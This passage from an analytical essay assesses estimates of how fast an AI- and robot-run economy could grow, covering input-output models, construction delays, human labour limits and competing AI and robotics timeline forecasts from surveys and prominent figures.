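For stage 1, Forethought multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better firms and a twofold gain from office staff moving to manual work, then rounds the result to ten. This estimate is probably too high. Good firms are good partly because they have good workers, so the calculation counts some of the gain twice. Producing ten times as much would also require far more machines and materials. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on American factories in which the leading plants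 produce only about 50% more than average from the same inputs. Only about a third of the productivity differences between plants comes from causes that AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management.

American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add in a year, and the estimate for stage 2 is based on this ratio. If that added value consisted entirely of new buildings and equipment, they could double their stock in about two years. Forethought expects night shifts and better management by AI to cut this to a year or less.

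The pace would then increase as robots became cheaper to build. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The first eightfold increase would take three years, the next 18 months and the one after that nine months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into six years, so some physical limit has to stop the acceleration.

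Forethought bases its limit of days or weeks on how fast animals reproduce. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. This shows that fast self-copying is physically possible, but animals don't have to build power stations or other infrastructure to reproduce, and stage 3 requires technology that nobody has. Forethought describes the note as rough.

### Binder's input-output calculation

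Binder's estimate for automated factories is more detailed. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. In 1945 the economist Wassily Leontief used such tables to predict the country's steel needs in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

Let *x* be the list of all industries' yearly outputs. If nobody consumes anything and all output goes back into production, then

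*x* = *A**x* + *D**x* + *g**K**x*.

*A* gives the materials and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* gives the replacement of worn-out equipment, and *K* gives the buildings and equipment each industry needs. The solution is the fastest growth rate *g* that the industries can sustain together, and the mix of industries that achieves it.

With a single industry, the equation becomes *g* = (1 − *a* − *d*) / *k*. Suppose each dollar of annual output uses up 40 cents of materials (*a*) and 10 cents of replacement parts (*d*), and requires 80 cents' worth of equipment (*k*). Then *g* = 0.5 / 0.8 ≈ 0.63 a year, and the industry doubles in about 1.1 years.

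*The AI Industrial Explosion* solves the equation for 398 American industries as they were in 2017, including the roads and water systems they depend on. It adds a robot industry and a computing industry to replace the workers. In this model, a $30,000 robot does the work of four full-time employees by working around the clock, and a $425,000 share of a data centre does the mental work of about 130. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be too high or too low by a factor of 100.

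The table adds the model's assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption added | Doubling time with today's working hours | Doubling time with factories running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| New buildings and equipment take time to come into use | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
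| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The main estimate of doubling roughly every year therefore applies to an economy that reinvests nearly all its output. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to raise reinvestment, and thinks reinvesting half of output would give a doubling time of 20 months.

Robots make up only 1.4% of output in this economy, so their price matters much less than it does to a single employer. But Binder's claim that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would have no significant effect is too strong. In the detailed results, that rise lengthens the doubling time at today's working hours from 1.2 years to 2.1. The assumption that one robot replaces four employees is also generous, since a robot working at a third of human speed for 20 hours a day replaces only about 1.2.

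Raw materials would slow growth less than one might expect. Mining is about 1% of output, and the metal this economy would need most is iron, which is abundant. Oil would run short once the economy had grown severalfold. With factories running day and night, the economy's doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years if solar panels and batteries supplied all its energy at the costs expected for 2030.

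The result does not depend on American data either. Treating labour as free, the same method gives doubling times of 1.0 to 1.8 years for 16 rich countries, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures are unreliable. The weak point is the assumption that robots and AI can do all the work in these industries. The tables show what would follow from this assumption but provide no evidence for it.

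### Getting there from today's economy

Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow this fast immediately. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates the quickest way to reach that growth without letting people's consumption fall below its current level. Energy production, the slowest of the essential industries to expand, takes about four years to double. If people save half of their income and new equipment takes six months to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

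Production redesigned for robots could be faster still. A factory without people needs no offices, and cheap robot labour would favour methods that use more labour and less machinery, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, though several of its assumptions are little more than guesses.

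Construction time then becomes a serious obstacle. If capital would grow at a rate *r* without delays, and new capital comes into use after a delay *τ*, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

*g* = *r* e^(−*gτ*).

A six-month delay lengthens a doubling time of 14 months to about 18 months, and one of four months to more than seven, because a faster-growing economy loses more growth during the delay. Forethought's doubling times of days or weeks are therefore impossible for anything like a present-day factory.

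### Knowledge that the tables leave out

Input-output tables list the electricity and machinery that a chip factory needs, but not its engineers' knowledge. Timothy B. Lee thinks most routine work in these factories is already automated. In his debate with Cotra, he argues that the remaining staff are there largely to repair machines, using knowledge that is hard to write down or move to another country. He therefore doubts that robots would make a chip factory much faster. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories, because the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips.

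Data centres account for only half a percent of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, but robots cannot work without chips. If companies could not build more chip factories, the number of robots would stop growing however much steel was available. Binder's model partly accounts for this by including the months a new chip factory needs before most of its chips work, a delay it assumes AI cannot remove.

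The specialists would still be available to train new staff and AI during the expansion, so the need to pass on their unwritten knowledge is more likely to slow the spread of chip factories than to prevent it.

### Slow adoption and regulation

Lee's main example of slow adoption is Starship, whose boxy, wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. Lee saw them at George Mason University six years before the debate and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that they needed more engineering to be reliable and easy to repair, that people still had to maintain them, and that delivering lunch earns too little.

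Binder replies that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion by a few years, but this doesn't address whether robots would save enough money to be widely adopted. Starship's delivery robots worked, but apparently didn't save enough to spread quickly. A robot that needs frequent repairs could have the same problem, however clever it was. If robots paid for themselves within months, employers would have a much stronger reason to buy them than anyone has to automate lunch deliveries.

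Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid that matches a person to 100 million or more cheap, repairable ones. Going from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, so he allows one to two years for each, which is at least as fast as the growth of solar panels.

Governments could also restrict robots. Binder thinks restrictions could slow an industrial explosion but hardly stop it, because a country that allowed robots would soon be far richer and better armed than one that restricted them. If economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much.

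That is a good argument against expecting a worldwide ban to last, but ordinary permits could still cause long delays. A mine or power line needs approval wherever it is built, and the fastest growth estimates assume no regulatory delays. Rules that kept robots out of homes and hospitals would matter less, because Binder's calculation does not depend on robots working there.

### The last tasks

Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the last 1%, somebody has to be at that mine. Binder answers that people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining ones.

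Suppose production now takes *L* hours of work a year, and people must always do a share *s* of the work. Producing *G* times as much then takes *sGL* hours of human work. If the workforce stays the same size, this cannot exceed *L*, so

*G* ≤ 1/*s*.

If people must do 5% of the work, output can grow at most 20-fold before labour runs short. At 1%, the limit is 100-fold. Lee's forecast is therefore compatible with enormous growth, though not with an economy that could carry on without people.

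The limit assumes that every worker can learn the remaining tasks and will move to wherever they are. If only a share *m* of the freed workers do so, it becomes

*G* ≤ [*s* + *m*(1 − *s*)] / *s*.

If 5% of the work still needs people, and one in ten of the workers freed from other jobs is willing and able to move into it, output can grow only 2.9-fold. If half of them move, it can grow 10.5-fold. An accountant in London can't easily become a mine mechanic in Chile, but high wages would persuade some people to move, and others could help by steering robots remotely.

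The human share *s* also has to include the time people spend travelling and waiting. One person on call at a mine that used to employ 200 is half a percent of the old workforce. But if two people used to repair telephone lines together and one of them still has to accompany a robot to every pole, the human share is half, even if that person does only 1% of the repair. Work spread over many small sites would therefore run short of people much sooner than work in large factories.

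If output doubled every year, it would reach the 20-fold limit in a little over four years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. To keep up that pace afterwards, engineers would have to halve the human share every year, and the tasks left would probably be the hardest to automate.

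## Forecasts of when, and why they differ

Published forecasts of when AI will outperform people range from before 2028 to the next century. The earliest all cover only cognitive work, so a forecaster can expect general AI within two years and still expect robots to take decades. Differing definitions explain only part of the range, because people who answer the same question also disagree by decades.

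### The researchers' dates

The most widely cited dates come from a survey by Grace and colleagues. In October 2023, they invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The survey took about 16 minutes and paid $50, and 15% of the people they reached replied. In a sample they checked, people working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, so the results overrepresent academics.

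| Survey year | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Each date is the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%. For each respondent *i*, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve *F*ᵢ(*t*), the probability that the milestone arrives by year *t*, to three answers. They then averaged the curves,

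*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*,

and found the year in which *F* reaches one half.

The 2023 forecast gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037. The chance then takes 20 years to reach 50% for high-level machine intelligence, rising two percentage points a year, and 79 years for full automation, rising about half a point a year. If respondents became five points more confident, the 50% date would move two or three years earlier for high-level machine intelligence and about ten years earlier for full automation. The fall in the full automation date from 2164 to 2116 therefore reflects a smaller change in opinion than it appears to.

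### Two questions, 69 years apart

The respondents' other answers fit poorly with one possible reason for this gap, that the word "occupations" brought physical work to mind. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics (91), science (77) and healthcare (56). Respondents also expected machines to replace surgeons before AI researchers.

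The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before respondents were asked about full automation, they had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants, AI researchers and a job they themselves thought especially hard to automate. They expected the automation of both surgeons and AI researchers to come later than high-level machine intelligence, although a surgeon's job consists of tasks. Picturing a particular job seems to make people think of reasons a machine could not do it. Also, only in the question about tasks were respondents told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

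Forecasts also vary with the form of the answer. Half the respondents named the years in which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, while the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second's.

Wording can thus move the forecast date by more than the 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys' forecasts. The 13-year shift is still informative, because Grace and colleagues asked the same question both times and found a significant change within a single format. The surveys provide stronger evidence that researchers' expectations moved sharply after ChatGPT than they do for 2047 as the right year.

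Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how far their own fields had come towards human-level performance since they started working in them. If that progress continued at a constant rate, the median time to reach human-level performance would be 19 years. This is much closer to the 24 years forecast for high-level machine intelligence than to the 93 for full automation, so the earlier date fits better with what researchers had seen in their own work.

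### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed forecasts in April and May 2026. It asked about an AI system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

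The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the milestone does not arrive this century. If we include that chance, the experts' figures imply a probability of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), so the probability reaches 50% sometime between those years.

The panel's forecast leaves out physical work, yet its date of 2050 is later than the 2047 that researchers gave in 2023 for all tasks, including physical ones. One reason may be that the panel had to predict when its own members would agree, and that agreement could lag behind the technology. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers.

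For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups to divide 100% between three scenarios for 2030. They collected the answers between October 2025 and February 2026. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world as cheaply and reliably as people. Economists gave this scenario 14.0%, superforecasters 12.6% and the general public 18.1%.

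These scenarios bundle office skills with robot skills, so someone who expected superhuman programmers and clumsy robots had to decide which mattered more. Even the slow scenario has robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes, so anyone who expected less had no good option. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a similar complaint about another survey from the same institute. It cites Adam Jonas, a Morgan Stanley analyst known for optimism about robots, who expected a general-purpose humanoid for household chores to take about another decade.

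Forecasters on open websites tend to give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates on Metaculus fell from 50 years away to five, even for definitions that include a test of robotics. In mid-2026, 112 forecasters there gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Such a robot could still be much worse than a person at most jobs.

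### General AI before 2030

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses the term for a system that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. In October, The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads the company, expected general AI within two to three years. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. A system could pass that test without being able to do physical work.

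Legg's and Hassabis's dates are close to the median from a survey of people who follow AI closely. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's median date for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. None of the three forecasts covers physical jobs such as plumbing or nursing. If Legg and Hassabis are right, though, people will soon be able to find out whether an AI that can do nearly all remote work can also operate a robot or engineer a better one.

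### Ten years or fifty

In 2026, Cotra and Lee debated when AI will become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep their mines, power stations, chip factories and robots running, and keep growing in number, if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee puts the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%, with a median forecast of 50 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

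Self-sufficiency is a different standard from the researcher survey's high-level machine intelligence, which must be better and cheaper than people at everything. Self-sufficient AI could be slower and more expensive than people as long as it kept going. But it would have to do without human help anywhere in the supply chain, so a single essential repair that no robot could make might prevent self-sufficiency.

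Cotra's date depends heavily on AI taking over AI research. In her post on Planned Obsolescence, she expects that within a couple of years AI will barely be able to do this research without humans. After another couple of years, it would contribute more than the human researchers, and within one more year it would do better without them. These stages take about five years in total, leaving about five more before her date for AI to master physical production and build what it needs.

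Researchers disagree about how much technological progress would speed up if AI took over research. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave about an even chance that one argument for a large speed-up is broadly correct: that AI doing nearly all research could make progress more than ten times faster within five years. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies.

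Cotra and Lee also disagree about what robots lack. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good control, in which case every advance in AI makes existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the problem is crude hands and short-lived bodies. He also expects mass production to take 10 to 20 years, so if the first robot to match a person appeared in 2036, their number would reach 100 million sometime between 2046 and 2056, which is when Lee begins to find self-sufficiency plausible. The evidence from teleoperation supports Cotra's view of what robot bodies can do, but it is little help in judging how long they last.

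Cotra and Lee disagree more about how many people AI would still need. Cotra asked whether a few thousand might be enough to support millions of robots. Lee was unsure of the number but thought tens of millions more likely, because the last tasks needing people are so widely scattered. They disagree less if people are allowed to help. Lee thinks AI could direct a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could do everything themselves.

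Part of Cotra's probability comes from a scenario that doesn't depend on ordinary robots, in which AI far more intelligent than any person invents tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades, a disagreement that progress in humanoid robots can't settle.

### What would change their minds

Both named developments that they would watch for over the next two or three years.

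| Observation | Conclusion | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robotics stagnates | Cotra would expect robots later | It advanced quickly, especially in the autumn |
| Robot hands improve along a clear trend | Cotra would know more about how much bodies hold robots back | Laboratory hands improved, but durability remains unproven |
| Machines take over few tasks in making chips and power | Cotra would expect self-sufficiency later | Cotra wants a count of the people AI still needs, and guesses tens of millions |
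| Humanoid numbers take off, even with poor hands | Lee would think he was wrong | Output roughly tripled in a year, from a small base |
| Humanoids quickly become cheap and easy to repair | Lee would expect it sooner | Small models are cheap, but most are too new to show how long they last |
| Robotics advances but few firms use humanoids | Lee would expect people to remain essential | Most humanoids still go to entertainment, research and data collection |

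Events have supported Cotra's view on the first point. The rise in humanoid numbers would support it too if the robots were doing useful work, but Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) reports that real-world use grew by only 10% in 2025.

### Robot makers and Rodney Brooks

The earliest dates for physical work come from people who sell robots or the chips that run them. In July 2024 Elon Musk wrote on X that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its own factories in 2025, and that he hoped it would be producing them in high volume for other companies in 2026. In January 2026 he told investors that Tesla's Optimus robots were not yet doing significant work in its factories. Musk has also predicted that robots will be better than the best human surgeons by about 2030.

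Jensen Huang, who heads Nvidia, said in March 2025 that humanoids would be widely used in factories in less than five years. That period has not ended, but few of the humanoids shipped in 2026 went to factories. Companies developing humanoids need Nvidia's chips to train them, so Nvidia profits whether or not the robots succeed.

Rodney Brooks's pessimism is unusually easy to check. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions, and he has scored them every New Year's Day since. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be on general sale before 2030, and that no laboratory robot would be able to get around almost any American home before 2026. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes what he nearly got wrong and what he missed in 2018. He retired the prediction tables in mid-2026, explaining in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*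 that few dates remained and many technologies had gone in directions nobody had expected.

Many of these predictions give a "no earlier than" date, which is wrong only if the event comes sooner, so a forecaster who chooses very late dates will rarely be wrong. Brooks's record is therefore good evidence against the people who promised more, but weaker evidence that his own dates are accurate. He also has a commercial interest, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

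Brooks's newer predictions run to 1 January 2036. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects deployed robots to remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond that date. He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers find new mechanical designs. In another 2026 essay, he argues that technologies such as electricity and container shipping took more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. This argument is about adoption, so it doesn't bear on when machines will be able to do the work.

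### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of humanoid robot production were much too low. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 for 2030, but manufacturers had shipped about that many in the first nine months of 2026, according to Counterpoint. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* predicted 1,000 for 2025, when the true figure was around 16,000. Morgan Stanley began 2026 expecting 14,000 in China that year, then raised its forecast to 28,000, and by June to 50,000, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026).

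Some sceptics also underestimated what robots could do in a demonstration. Benjie Holson, who designed the test with keys and peanut butter, expected its hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within about three months. Holson told Scientific American that he had cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He still expects at least six years because laboratory successes take a long time to become products, as they did with self-driving cars.

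Optimistic forecasts about useful physical work have been less accurate. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by the early 2020s. In 2026 the best laundry robots were reliable with simple items but slower than people. In later surveys, researchers pushed back their dates for automating the work of truck drivers, shop assistants and surgeons, but brought forward their date for AI researchers.

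The 2023 respondents also got the order of some milestones wrong. According to Grace and colleagues, they expected that a robot would be able to wire a new house in 17 years, and that AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help to, by 2040. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof came more than 20 years before the respondents' date, and that same autumn a leading model still could not get a robot to insert a plug. Alpöge guided the approach, so the proof was not quite the unaided solution that the 2023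 survey described.

Experts have underestimated AI at other computer work as well. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Before that survey ended, METR had already measured a task length of just over three hours.

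One broad forecast looks fairly accurate. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected that machines could do 60% of paid tasks by 2028. McKinsey estimated that, as of late 2025, technology could automate 57% of American working hours, including technology still in the laboratory. The two figures use different units, and most of McKinsey's total is non-physical work. The survey respondents also gave even odds to machines being able to do 90% of tasks by 2043 and 99% by 2068, so they expected the step from 90% to 99% to take 25 years, as long as the step from the 2018 level to 90%.

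Accuracy on short-term forecasts does not show whose long-term forecasts are more reliable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. Both groups can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how much work will remain to reach human-level AI after AI passes the tests.

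### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | What it predicts | Date | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI with typical human cognitive abilities | Before 2028, more likely than not | Rapid progress at cognitive work continues |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 | Rapid progress at cognitive work continues |
| AI Futures Project survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 | Respondents' separate judgements |
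| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | Respondents' separate judgements, and agreement among the panel |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 | The same standard, after thinking about particular jobs |
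| Economists in Karger and colleagues | AI better at most cognitive and physical tasks | 14% chance by 2030 | Robots keep pace with software |
| Cotra | AI that can sustain itself without people | By 2036, more likely than not | AI speeds up its own research, and robots mainly lack good control |
| Lee | AI that can sustain itself without people | About 2076, with under 10% by 2046 | Durable bodies, repairs and the last tasks take decades |
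| Jensen Huang | Wide use of humanoids in factories | Before 2030 | Training on large amounts of data makes robots useful |
| Elon Musk | Robots better than the best surgeons | About 2030 | Training on large amounts of data makes robots skilled |
| Adam Jonas | A general-purpose humanoid for household chores | About 2035 | Both robot bodies and AI still need to improve |
| Brooks | Robots in use with hands as dexterous as a person's | After 2036 | Robots cannot learn touch from video |
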